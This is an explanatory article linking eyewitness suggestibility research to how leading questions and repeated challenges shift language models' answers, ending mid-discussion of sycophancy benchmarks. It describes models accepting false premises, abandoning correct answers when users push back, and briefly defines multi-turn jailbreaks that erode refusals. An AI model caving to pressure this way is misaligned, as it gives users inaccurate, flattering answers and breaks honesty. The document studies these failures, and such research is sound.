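# How suggestive multi-turn questioning contaminates a language model's later judgments

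## What are suggestion and contamination, in a witness and in a language model?

Suggestive questioning conveys, through its wording or persistence, which answer the questioner expects or assumes. Psychologists have studied its effects on eyewitnesses since the 1970s, because witnesses questioned this way may later report things that did not happen. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also change their answers depending on what came earlier in a conversation. Some conversations lead them to comply with requests they would normally decline.

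In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a brief videotape of a car accident and then asked them ten questions. Half the students read a question about how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road. The other half read the same question with no mention of a barn. The videotape showed no barn. A week later, Loftus asked all the students whether they had seen one, and 17.3% of the first group said yes, compared with 2.7% of the second.

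*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about the Normans from a passage of text. When a user asks how many settlements the Normans controlled, the model replies that the passage gives no number. When the user asks, with the same passage, for the total population "given that" the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each, the model multiplies and answers 4,800.

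The two cases match only in part. Both questions present a detail as already established, but the model may simply be doing the arithmetic the user wanted, and Madiraju grants that going along with a stated premise is cooperative in ordinary conversation. The replies in which a model introduced an invented figure with the words "The passage states" are stronger evidence of contamination, because nobody had asked it to suppose that the figure was in the passage. The timing also differs, since Loftus's students showed the effect a week later, when they answered a different, neutral question, whereas the model gave 4,800 in reply to the same question that contained the premise. To match Loftus's experiment, the user would have to ask the model a few turns later what number of settlements the passage gives.

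### The basic terms

A leading question is one whose wording implies the answer or takes a disputed fact for granted. One word can make a question leading. In an earlier study that Loftus recounts, 100 students watched a film of a car accident and answered questionnaires that differed only in an article: "Did you see a broken headlight?" or "Did you see the broken headlight?" Students who read "the" were more likely to report having seen an item, whether or not it had appeared in the film. The barn question is similar because it makes sense only if there was a barn.

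Post-event misinformation is false detail about an event that a witness encounters afterward, for example in a leading question or from another witness. The misinformation effect is the resulting drop in the accuracy of the witness's report. In forced confabulation, the witness makes up the false detail because the interviewer insists on an answer the witness doesn't have. This difference in who produces the falsehood is relevant to language models, because their own earlier replies become part of their later input.

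A language model's refusal is its declining a request that its developers trained it to decline. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards the view its user expresses. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a narrower test, under which a reply is sycophantic only if the user has given some cue to a belief or preference, the reply moves towards that cue, and in doing so the model gives up some independent judgement or leaves out a correction it should have made. Neither warmth alone nor a change of answer in response to new evidence meets this test.

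A multi-turn jailbreak is a conversation that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, models them as an adversary pursuing a harmful objective across turns and adapting each query to what came before. The attack succeeds if a judge's score for the output reaches a set threshold within the allowed number of turns. Unlike an attack under this definition, suggestion doesn't require an adversary. A well-meaning interviewer can mislead a witness, and a mistaken user can mislead a model.

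### How a chat model uses its context

A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The context is all the text it reads before that reply, including its own earlier replies. A turn is one message from the user or the model. The model's weights, the numbers that define it, store what it learned in training, and an ordinary conversation does not change them.

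The model itself therefore carries nothing from one turn to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request as "independent and stateless". The application around the model keeps the transcript and sends all of it again with every new message. Some services now store the transcript on their own servers, so the application only has to send the latest turn. The model still reads the whole transcript, and OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens in the conversation as input.

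Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", so an experimenter can write an answer for the model and see how it affects the next one. The nearest equivalent with a human witness would be persuading someone that they had given testimony they never gave.

A model may not have the whole conversation in its context. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and companies differ in how they treat this text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives an example of a conversation that keeps the visible messages from step to step but drops the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the context by default, and many older ones strip it. So a model asked to defend an earlier answer may have the reasoning that led to it, or only the answer. When a conversation grows too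 long for the context, the service may replace the early turns with a summary, or a chat interface may drop the oldest turns first.

Anthropic likens the context window, which holds all this text, to "working memory". The comparison is helpful up to a point. Loftus's students could not watch the film again and had only their memory of it. The passage about the Normans stays in the context word for word, beside the invented figure, unless the service trims it, so a model can later get the passage wrong while the correct text is still available. When the question is about general knowledge rather than a supplied text, the model relies on its weights, which puts it closer to the witness's position.

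The other large difference is that an experimenter can ask a model again in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation, so the same model can serve as its own comparison as many times as the budget allows. Loftus needed a second group of students because nobody can return a student to the state she was in before she read about the barn.

A new chat can still draw on earlier context, however. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, when a user has memory turned on, the assistant can use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A suggestion made in one chat could therefore, in principle, carry over into a later one. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes the closest option to a fresh context for an ordinary user, a temporary chat in "Unpersonalized" mode, which uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins. Even in this mode, OpenAI may make limited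 use of earlier context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### A definition of contamination

Models usually choose each next token with some randomness, so the same question can get different replies. We therefore compare distributions of answers. If x is the question, y an answer and c the earlier conversation, then p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers y with no history, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that it answers y after history c.

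Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use nearly this notation. They define a belief shift as the change

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c),

where ∅ stands for an empty history, and they measure it by putting the same question to a model before and after a debate, a persuasion attempt or a long stretch of reading. The shifts were sometimes large. Contamination is a narrower idea. It is a change from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c) when c gives no good reason for the change.

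In the Norman example, the passage is part of x because the model needs it under both conditions. Suppose the model replies that the passage gives no number of settlements in 95 of 100 fresh contexts, but in only 70 of 100 after an exchange built on the invented figure. The drop of 25 replies is contamination, because the exchange told the model nothing about what the passage contains. Comparing one reply from before the exchange with one from after would show much less, because the two could differ by chance.

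Without the condition about reasons, the definition would count good behaviour as a fault. If the user had pasted in the next page of the book and it gave the number, the model should have changed its answer. Similarly, some of the shifts that Geng and colleagues record in debates may be responses to sound arguments. They did not design their measure to distinguish those shifts from the rest, and it does not.

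*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns the distinction into two requirements. For each question, it sets up two contexts, C and C′, whose evidence supports opposite answers, and adds assertions of authority at three levels of strength, plus a version without pressure for comparison. "Pressure independence" requires that the assertions not change the answer. "Evidence responsiveness" requires that the answers under C and C′ differ at every level of pressure. A model whose answers didn't depend on its context would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

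*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as updating towards the user's belief more than the evidence it provides justifies. On this view the fault is one of degree, since a user who says she works in the archive has given the model some reason to believe her. The paper finds that attempts to reduce sycophancy make models less responsive to context in general if they don't specify how much weight to give the user's word. In an ideal case, Bayes' rule would set that weight by comparing how likely the user's remark would be if the answer were true with how likely it would be if the answer were false, but in real conversations nobody knows those probabilities.

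What counts as a good reason also depends on the question. A student who reads "when it passed the barn" might sensibly infer that the experimenter, who knows the film, knows of a barn. That would be a fair reason to say there probably was a barn, but not to report having seen one. In another experiment, Loftus urged the students to answer from memory and not to make inferences, which rules out reading the question as asking whether there probably was a barn. Madiraju's main design has no such instruction, so its results cannot show that a model failed a check it was asked to make.

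Contamination is harder to identify in refusals, because honest context can make a request acceptable. Suppose a user asks how a certain fraud works and explains that she trains bank staff to spot it. If the explanation is true, the model has a good reason to help. But a fraudster can type the same words, and the model usually can't check whether they are true. The clearest evidence of contamination therefore comes from histories that offer no justification, true or false, and still change whether the model refuses. The change can run in either direction, so a model that declines a harmless request only because it declined something else a moment earlier is also contaminated.

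### What it means for witness research to predict a model's behaviour

The literature on witnesses is so large that someone could find a human result resembling almost any odd model behavior after the fact. To show that this literature predicts model behavior, researchers have to use a finding about witnesses to pick out a conversational pattern in advance, then test whether that pattern changes the model's judgments. The test needs matched controls, which are comparison conversations that differ only in the feature under test. An empty history is a poor control because a suggestive conversation differs from it in length and topic as well as in suggestion.

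Loftus's fourth experiment tested whether the barn result arose merely because the word "barn" had stuck in the students' heads. Loftus showed a new group of 150 people a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage, and divided them into three groups. The first group answered questions that presupposed things absent from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The second answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" The third answered only filler questions. A week later everyone answered the direct questions. The rate of false "yes" answers was 29.2% in the presupposition group, 15.6% in the direct-question group and 8.4% in the filler group. The presupposition group's rate was significantly higher than the direct-question group's, but the direct-question group's rate was not significantly higher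 than the filler group's, so mention alone does not account for the effect.

If the witness finding also applies to language models, earlier questions that presuppose a false detail should shift a model's later answers more than earlier questions that only ask about it. If both shifted the answers equally, suggestion would have had no effect beyond that of mentioning the detail, and the prediction would be wrong even though the model's answers had changed.

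Researchers have begun to build similar controls for models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and varies one added sentence. In some versions, the sentence says that a stranger or a professor gave a certain letter as the answer. One control has no added sentence, and another adds an irrelevant one (the user would really like to get this right). A third control, which serves the same purpose as Loftus's direct questions, only notes that the letter is among the choices.

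The strictest control comes from Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, a study of self-commitment, the pull of a model's own earlier answer on its answer to a different question. The model reads a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then a one-word answer that Armstrong has placed in its own turn, then a second question such as "Is chess physically demanding?" The two versions of the conversation differ in one token, the Yes or the No. Armstrong measures the "coupling" between the questions as

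κ = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No),

where q₂ is the second question, a₁ is the planted answer and ℓ is the log-odds of Yes, meaning the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. A positive κ means that the first answer pulls the second towards itself. Since everything else is identical, any difference must come from that one token. No experiment on people can come close to this.

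Findings about people may not carry over to language models. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on seven phenomena from research on human memory. The models coped better than people do with material that made no sense. They also depended less on the order in which they received information, so a prediction that relies on the order of events in an interview could well fail for a model.

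A successful prediction would not establish the mechanism. Loftus interpreted her results as a change in the memory itself, which now included the false detail. That cannot literally be what happens when the original passage is still in the model's context, though there might be a looser resemblance. Similar behaviour can have different mechanisms even among language models. In all 22 models that Armstrong studied, removing a single direction in the model's internal activity left at most 17% of the coupling, but the components that read that direction varied considerably. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions), the ten highest-scoring attention heads, which move information between tokens, accounted for all of the coupling. In the models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 28–40%.

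*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers a guessing game in which a model, when asked afterwards, reports that its number was 7. The question added new text to the context, and the answer comes from the state produced by that new text, so it does not establish that the model had settled on 7 beforehand. By the same reasoning, a model's account of why it changed its answer under questioning is weak evidence about the cause.

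A reliable prediction of a model's behaviour can help people choose which conversations to test or which questions to avoid, even if they don't know why it holds. The mechanism matters more when borrowing safeguards from witness interviews, though not equally for all of them. Removing a leading question also removes the suggestion, so it hardly matters why the suggestion would have had an effect. But a technique that works by helping a person search their memory has no obvious counterpart in a model that has the transcript in its context.

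## Why do suggestive interviews change what witnesses report?

The right safeguard against a suggestive question depends on why the question changes the witness's answer. If the question has damaged her memory, the correct detail may be gone. If she remembers correctly but assumes the interviewer knows better, a different interviewer might still get the correct answer from her. Psychologists have argued about which of these happens since the 1970s, when two sets of experiments on car accidents started the debate.

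### The founding experiments

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 college students films of car accidents. They asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into each other". For the other groups, the verb was "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". The average estimates ranged from about 41 miles per hour for "smashed" to about 32 for "contacted", with "hit" at about 34.

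This result alone is little evidence about memory. Speed is hard to judge from a film, and a student hesitating between 30 and 40 miles per hour could have used the verb as a hint. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, with 150 students, to see whether the verb would affect the answer to a different question. A week after the film, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. According to Themantic Education's *Key Study*, a teaching summary, 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" said they had seen glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed.

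The earlier question did not mention glass, so these students were not repeating a detail from it. Loftus and Palmer proposed that information from the film and the question merges into one memory. Students who remembered a more violent crash would then fill in the glass that usually goes with one. But, as with the barn, students might only have inferred that there was glass, and the counts fit either explanation.

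In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) asked some people a question that contradicted what they had seen. Across five experiments and a pilot study, 1,242 people watched slides in which a red car drives up to an intersection, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the intersection and half saw a yield sign. They then answered a questionnaire. One question was whether another car had passed the red car while it was stopped at the sign, and for some participants this question named the wrong sign.

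In the best-known of these experiments, participants had to choose between a slide with the stop sign and a slide with the yield sign. Of those whose question had named the correct sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one. People who guessed would be right about half the time, so the question must have led at least some of the misled participants to choose the wrong sign. The misleading question also had a larger effect when it came just before the test, after memory of the slides had weakened, than when it came right after the slides. A weaker memory makes a contradiction harder to notice. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful repeat of the basic result by Wiechert and colleagues in 2025.

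### Three explanations

Loftus explained these results, like those with the barn, by a change in the memory itself. In the strongest version of this idea, the yield sign overwrites the stop sign. In a weaker version, both survive, but the newer detail blocks recall of the older one. The right cue might bring back a blocked memory, but it can't bring back an overwritten one.

According to the source-monitoring account, the witness accurately remembers the yield sign but thinks she saw it in the slides, when she actually read about it in the questionnaire. *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* (Szpitalak and Polczyk, 2021) describes this account as probably the most popular explanation today.

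The witness may also answer "yield" even though her memory is fine, because she trusts the questionnaire more than herself or thinks the experimenter wants that answer. Trust does affect which details people accept. In an experiment that Dodd and Bradshaw published in 1980, people rejected false details about a car accident when they came from a lawyer representing the driver, but accepted the same details when no source was given.

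### McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test

In 1985 McCloskey and Zaragoza pointed out that the choice between two signs cannot separate these explanations. *The "memory" misinformation effect may not be caused by memory failures* (Polczyk, 2017) illustrates their argument with a tool. Participants see a hammer, and some later read about a screwdriver. In the standard test they choose between "hammer" and "screwdriver", but McCloskey and Zaragoza replaced "screwdriver" with "wrench". If reading about the screwdriver had harmed the memory of the hammer, misled participants should choose "hammer" less often than the others even on this test.

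To see why this works, suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 40 remember the hammer at the end and 60 never took it in. In the control group, those 60 guess and half are right, which makes 70 correct answers. In the misled group, 30 of the 60 remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it because they have no reason to doubt what they read. The other 30 guess and half are right, which makes 55 correct answers. The misled group gives 15 fewer correct answers, although nobody in it has forgotten anything.

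| Invented example, correct answers out of 100 | Hammer or screwdriver | Hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 70 | 70 |
| Misled group, no memory harmed | 55 | 70 |
| Misled group, 10 people have lost the hammer | 45 | 65 |

When the choice is between the hammer and the wrench, the 30 people who remember the screwdriver have to guess like everyone else, and the gap disappears. The gap would remain only if some participants had lost their memory of the hammer, as in the last row. In McCloskey and Zaragoza's experiments, the misled participants did as well as the controls. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no evidence that misinformation impairs memory of the original, and that the earlier results could be explained without such impairment.

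The modified test is therefore evidence against the idea that misinformation commonly erases people's memory of what they saw, but it is less informative about subtler effects. When other researchers measured response times, misled participants were as accurate as controls on the modified test but slower, which suggests that the false detail somehow interfered. The test also can't detect whether someone has come to believe she saw a screwdriver, because it gives her no way to report it. She may choose "hammer" because some memory of the hammer survives alongside the false one. The test doesn't apply to Loftus's barn study, because the film showed nothing that the false detail could replace.

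McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument did not settle the matter. Thirteen years later, *A theoretical review of the misinformation effect* (Ayers and Reder, 1998) still compared explanations based on altered memories, blocked memories, mistaken sources and the demands of the task, and described some of the results as conflicting.

### Giving the wrong answer while remembering the right one

McCloskey and Zaragoza suggested that some participants remember both versions and choose the false one because they trust the experimenter. Blank tested this in 1998 by asking participants after the memory test whether they had noticed any discrepancies. Polczyk reports that they had noticed them in up to half of all cases. Participants who had noticed discrepancies but had not been warned still gave the false answer more than 40% of the time. In Blank's further analyses, the main reason appeared to be doubt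 about their own memory.

Polczyk repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In the first of three experiments, 407 students in Kraków watched a four-minute video of a jewellery robbery in which a yellow car appears, then read a summary that called the car red. Asked about the video, 30.2% of them answered "red", compared with one of 17 students in a control group. Polczyk then told them that the video and the text differed in places and asked them to mark the questions where they had noticed a difference. Noticing the contradiction evidently helped, but it did not prevent the error. Of the 248 students who marked the question about the car, 24.2% had answered "red", compared with 45.3% of those who did not mark it.

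Marking a question is weak evidence of a good memory, however. A student might mark the car because she vaguely felt that something was wrong, or might have realized it only after Polczyk announced that there were differences. In his third experiment, Polczyk used a stricter standard, counting participants as aware only if they could state both what the film had shown and what the text had claimed. Of 281 people who had received no warning, 27 met this standard, and four of those 27 had given the text's answer when asked about the film. Another 155 people gave the text's answer without meeting the standard.

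So some people do give in even though they know better, but how common they are depends heavily on the measure. Szpitalak and Polczyk report in *Distortions in eyewitness memory* that about 20% to 68% of those who gave in were aware of the discrepancy. Under the strict standard of Polczyk's third experiment, four people out of 159, or about 2.5%, qualified. The looser figures are probably too high, but the strict one may be too low, since someone can knowingly follow the text and later forget one of the two colours.

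Why people give in is also less clear than Blank's result suggests. In Polczyk's second experiment, 74% of the unwarned participants who noticed the discrepancy and gave in said they had doubted their own memory, but so did 73% of those who noticed it and resisted. Polczyk also compared the two groups on questionnaires for compliance, suggestibility and the need for quick, definite answers, and found no significant differences. He thinks social psychology will do better than memory research at explaining why people give in, but his data don't yet show what sets them apart from those who resist.

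### When the original is still available

Misinformation can change people's answers even when they can look up the original, which suggests that it doesn't work only through memory. Polak (2012), in *Efekt dezinformacji w zadaniu nie-pamięciowym* ("Misinformation effect in a non-memory task"), showed 60 people a video of a crime and then gave them a misleading press article about it. They could consult both while answering questions about the video, but they still gave wrong answers that came from the article.

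Szpitalak and Polczyk cite later experiments by Polak and colleagues with the same outcome, and argue that participants who can check the sources cannot be misremembering them or confusing one with the other. This is true only of participants who do check. A person who feels sure that the car was red has no reason to replay the video, and her confidence could come from the kind of memory error that the experiment was supposed to exclude. Laziness may also play a part, although the effect has appeared even when experimenters cued the video to the moment that refuted the false detail, so checking would have taken seconds.

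Of all the findings on witnesses, this one comes closest to the situation of a language model with the whole transcript in its context. But a person can choose not to rewatch the video, whereas a model processes its entire context for every reply. The people most like the model are those who watched the video again and still answered from the article, and memory failure explains their answers less well than it explains anyone else's.

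*Can You Trust What You Hear?* had participants listen to an audio recording while reading subtitles that misstated what the speaker said, so they could not avoid encountering both versions. The subtitles affected what participants later recalled. Those who noticed the mismatch were less likely to judge the recording incriminating. The error may arise earlier than in Polak's experiment, because a subtitle can change what a listener hears when speech is unclear. Text in a model's context has no ambiguity of sound, so Polak's design is the better comparison.

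### Interrogative suggestibility

In the experiments so far, the pressure came from written text. In a police interview, it also comes from a person who asks the questions and reacts to the answers. Gudjonsson and Clark (1986) proposed a theory of "interrogative suggestibility", a person's tendency to accept what an interviewer communicates during formal questioning. *Interrogative Suggestibility Revisited* (Polczyk, Kuczek and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the theory's conditions: the witness must be uncertain of the answer, trust the interviewer's intentions, and believe that she ought to be able to answer. A witness who is sure of what she saw, distrusts the interviewer, or feels free to say "I don't know" should be hard to mislead.

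The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures this tendency with a short story that the examiner reads aloud. After a delay, the examiner asks 20 questions about the story, 15 of them leading. For example, the examiner asks whether the woman's glasses broke in the struggle, although the story does not mention broken glasses. The yield score is the number of leading questions whose suggestion the person accepts. The examiner then says that the person made many mistakes, regardless of how well they did, urges them to be more careful and asks all the questions again. The shift score is the number of answers that clearly change.

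Shift measures how much a person's answers change after criticism, counting changes from wrong to right the same as changes from right to wrong. The separate scores are useful because a person can resist the wording of the questions but still change their answers once the examiner expresses disapproval.

A British murder case illustrates how trust might affect suggestibility. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (Gudjonsson, 2021) gives an account of Engin Raghip, one of the "Tottenham Three" convicted of killing a police officer during a riot in 1985. According to this account, an expert tested Raghip before the trial and found his suggestibility to be average. In 1988 Gudjonsson tested him on two versions of the scale, 11 days apart, and found it abnormally high. The Court of Appeal turned Raghip down because the results disagreed. Gudjonsson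 then learned that Raghip had been suspicious of the first expert, who had annoyed him, and went on to study how suspicion and anger affect the scores. His findings helped to get the case back before the court, and Raghip won his appeal in 1991. The explanation fits the theory, but Gudjonsson arrived at it after seeing the scores, so the case doesn't test the theory.

Someone who accepts a suggestion may believe it or may only be going along with it. To tell these apart, Mastroberardino and Marucci (2013) gave people a questionnaire after the scale that asked where each detail had come from. In up to about 12% of responses for yield and 13% for shift, people went along with the examiner even though they knew the detail came only from the questions. In a later study with a modified procedure, Polczyk and colleagues found that participants who knew the story lacked a detail still gave the suggested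 answer in up to 34% of cases.

Gudjonsson has since revised the theory and now regards confusion about sources as the main mechanism. Polczyk and colleagues object that knowing where a detail came from doesn't guarantee that a person will reject it. In their three newest experiments, suggestibility was highest when participants wrongly attributed the suggested detail to the story, but a significant share gave in without making that mistake.

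The scale's suggestions are also more obvious than those most witnesses encounter, since most legal systems forbid interviewers to suggest information to a witness who is testifying. When Polczyk and colleagues used a version with milder questions, both yield and shift fell. Scores on the standard scale may therefore be better for comparing people with one another than for estimating how often an ordinary interview misleads them.

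### Praise and criticism: the McMartin experiments

In 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, accused a teacher at the McMartin Preschool of abusing her son. Interviewers then questioned several hundred children, many of whom described abuse, sometimes bizarre. The criminal trials ended in 1990 without a conviction. In the recorded interviews, the interviewers asked many leading questions. They also praised children who made accusations, criticized those who did not, and told children what others had said.

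*More Than Suggestion* (Garven, Wood and colleagues, 1998) tested whether these additional techniques mattered. A man visited a group of children aged three to six and read them a story. A week later, interviewers asked the children about the visit, including about things the man had not done. One group heard only suggestive questions, while the other was also exposed to the social techniques from the McMartin interviews. The first group made false accusations in response to 17% of the misleading questions, and the second group did so in response to 58%. The added techniques caused the difference, but the experiment could not show which of them was responsible because they were used together.

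In *Allegations of Wrongdoing* (2000), Garven and colleagues tested the effects of praise and criticism separately from those of statements about what other children had said. They questioned 120 children aged five to seven about a classroom visitor. When the interviewer rewarded accusations and showed disappointment at denials, the children made 35% of the possible false accusations about ordinary misdeeds, compared with 12% without this feedback. For fantastic events, such as the visitor taking them from school in a helicopter, the rates were 52% and 5%.

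The helicopter answers are difficult to explain as failures of memory. Few five-year-olds would confuse being asked about a helicopter ride with having taken one, and hardly any claimed to have taken one without the feedback. They had probably learned which answer pleased the interviewer. However, they repeated the accusations when a second interviewer questioned them without praise or criticism. An answer that starts as compliance can therefore persist after the pressure ends, either because the child has come to believe it or because she wants to be consistent. People who are forced to confabulate also sometimes come to believe what they invented.

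### How large and lasting are the effects outside the laboratory?

Critics have long doubted how well these experiments generalise to real crimes. Kenchel (2019), in *Does Choice of Eyewitness Research Materials Influence Findings?*, examines the complaint that the materials aren't vivid enough, since participants usually watch a video or slides in safety. The misleading details also tend to be minor, such as the time on a clock, which a witness is less likely to notice than a gun. People are harder to mislead about details they noticed. In Polczyk's second experiment, 62.0% of unwarned participants accepted a false time on a street clock, but only 38.6% accepted a false colour for the car.

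The way researchers test memory can also inflate the effect. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, misinformation had about twice as large an effect when participants had to recognize the right answer as when they recalled the event freely. Police interviews that let witnesses describe events in their own words may therefore show a smaller effect than laboratory recognition tests. In the same experiment, false details influenced participants less when a person slipped them into conversation than when they appeared in a written statement.

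Defenders of the research reply that the effect persists under more realistic conditions. In *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, participants experienced a laboratory stand-in for a traumatic event. Their odds of answering correctly about a detail were about 2.4 times as high when nobody had misled them about it. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of military personnel who went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation during a training exercise. Some later received misinformation about the event or their interrogator, and even these trained people were vulnerable to it. This study answers the complaint about videos because the participants lived through the event themselves, although they knew it was an exercise.

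Suggestion can change more than minor details. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* describes an experiment in which 24 people read four stories about their childhood, three of them true and one a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall. Six people came to remember the false event. This shows that such memories are possible, but it doesn't establish how often an interviewer would produce one. The group was very small, and the true stories had come from a family member, which gave participants unusually good reason to trust the false one too.

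There is less evidence on how long the effects last. Loftus still found them after a week in the experiments with the barn and the broken glass, and in *False Memory ≠ False Memory* a week's delay did not change how often people endorsed the false details. But a witness may wait months or years for a trial and hear the same suggestion many times in between. Loftus and colleagues cite an experiment in which misinformation had more effect when people encountered it three times during questioning than when they encountered it once, especially if it reached them in different forms.

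Real interrogations can also be far more severe than anything an ethics committee would allow. In 1980 Iceland's Supreme Court convicted six people over the disappearance of two men. According to Gudjonsson, there were no bodies or forensic evidence, only confessions that the police had coerced. Investigators had questioned five of the six for 120 to 340 hours each and kept one in solitary confinement for 741 days. In proven American cases of false confession, questioning lasted 16.3 hours on average, whereas American police officers estimate that interrogations usually last about 1.6 to 4.2 hours.

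If suggestion grows stronger with time and pressure, laboratory experiments may well underestimate its effect in cases like these. But the cases have no control group, and exhaustion, isolation and fear also affected the suspects. Gudjonsson distinguishes suspects who come to believe they committed the crime from those who only agree with the police to escape the pressure. Both groups confess, so the number of false confessions doesn't measure how often questioning changes what people remember.

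## Do leading questions and planted falsehoods shift a model's answers?

The two scores on Gudjonsson's scale, yield and shift, have close equivalents for language models. A model's yield is the share of false suggestions it accepts. Its shift is the share of its initially correct answers that it abandons when the user challenges them. This is narrower than Gudjonsson's shift score, which also counts changes from wrong to right. Both measures require questions with checkable answers, such as sums, exam questions and questions about facts anyone can look up.

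### Why both directions of change matter

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The user then challenges every answer, and the model abandons 20 of its 80 right answers and corrects 5 of its 20 wrong ones. Its shift is 20/80, or 25%, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 65% (80 − 20 + 5 = 65).

Neither number can stand in for the other. The table adds two more invented models that also start with 80 right answers.

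| Invented example | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Total changed | Shift | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 25 | 25% | 65% |
| Model B | 20 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 40 | 25% | 80% |
| Model C | 5 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 25 | 6% | 95% |

Models A and B have the same shift, but only A becomes less accurate. Models A and C change the same number of answers when challenged, but A becomes much less accurate and C much more accurate, so a researcher who reports only how often a model changes its answers can't tell A from C.

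*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive", and notes that a progressive change is not clearly an error. According to *PARROT* (2025), an earlier test called SycEval found that models changed their answers after a rebuttal in about 58% of cases, but most of these changes corrected a wrong answer.

A correction doesn't prove that the model re-evaluated the question. A model that reverses every answer the user disputes will correct many mistakes, especially on yes/no questions, where the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one. A model can also abandon its answer without adopting the user's view, so *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) separately counts changes from a correct answer to "Uncertain".

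### Yield: false premises and false details

Current models rarely accept well-known falsehoods. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), each of six chatbots affirmed misleading claims about elections at most 4% of the time, although two gave vague or hedging replies to about a fifth. The models in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* consistently rejected eleven common myths, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer.

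In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 100 questions that each assumed something false, for example that traffic lights detect waiting cars with weight sensors in the road. These questions are the closest match to Loftus's barn question. Four commercial models each failed to state the correct fact in their first reply to between 2 and 8 of the questions. They probably accepted the false premise less often than that, since a reply can leave out the correction without accepting the premise.

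Kelley's *Study*, a University of Arizona news release, describes an experiment in which researchers repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, which they knew less about. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) tested models with false details about films and books. Claude resisted them strongly, GPT and Grok moderately, and Gemini and DeepSeek weakly.

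In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) offer the explanation that merely reading a claim raises a model's confidence in it. A model that has no information about an actor might put 60% confidence in the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% in the claim that he was born in 1990. To test this, they took 1,000 trivia questions, had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produce ten candidate answers to each, and asked it how likely each candidate was to be correct. Since only one answer can be right, the ten probabilities should add up to no more than 1. The totals were higher, on average, for questions that the model had answered wrongly. Gudjonsson's theory similarly predicts that witnesses are more suggestible when they are uncertain.

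Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that this behaviour may not be strictly irrational, because the fact that someone wrote the claim is some evidence for it. But this evidence is weak and can't support two incompatible birth years equally well.

Models can also give in often to users' wrong claims when the evidence is an image. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in about half the time or more on three of four sets of image questions. On the fourth set, they gave in only about 20% and 1% of the time, respectively, so how often a model gives in on one kind of question is a poor guide to how often it will on another.

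### Shift: challenges to a correct answer

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ask Again, Then Fail*, waited for a model to answer correctly and then asked "Are you sure?", disagreed, or suggested a particular wrong answer. On a set of yes/no questions that require some reasoning, asking "Are you sure?" cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 67% to 22%. When the user suggested a wrong answer to arithmetic problems, ChatGPT abandoned 79% of its correct answers. Xie and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so accuracy could only fall, and their results can't show whether the same challenges would also have corrected mistakes.

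In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) asked three small models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers up to seven times. They used one of four kinds of follow-up: telling the model its answer was wrong, asking whether it was sure, citing other people's opinions, or stating a wrong answer as fact. In one set of conversations, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% after the first follow-up to 30% after the seventh. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 49% to 27%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29–34% after one follow-up, depending on the kind, and 4–9% after seven. Most of Llama's questions had ten options, so guessing would have scored about 10%.

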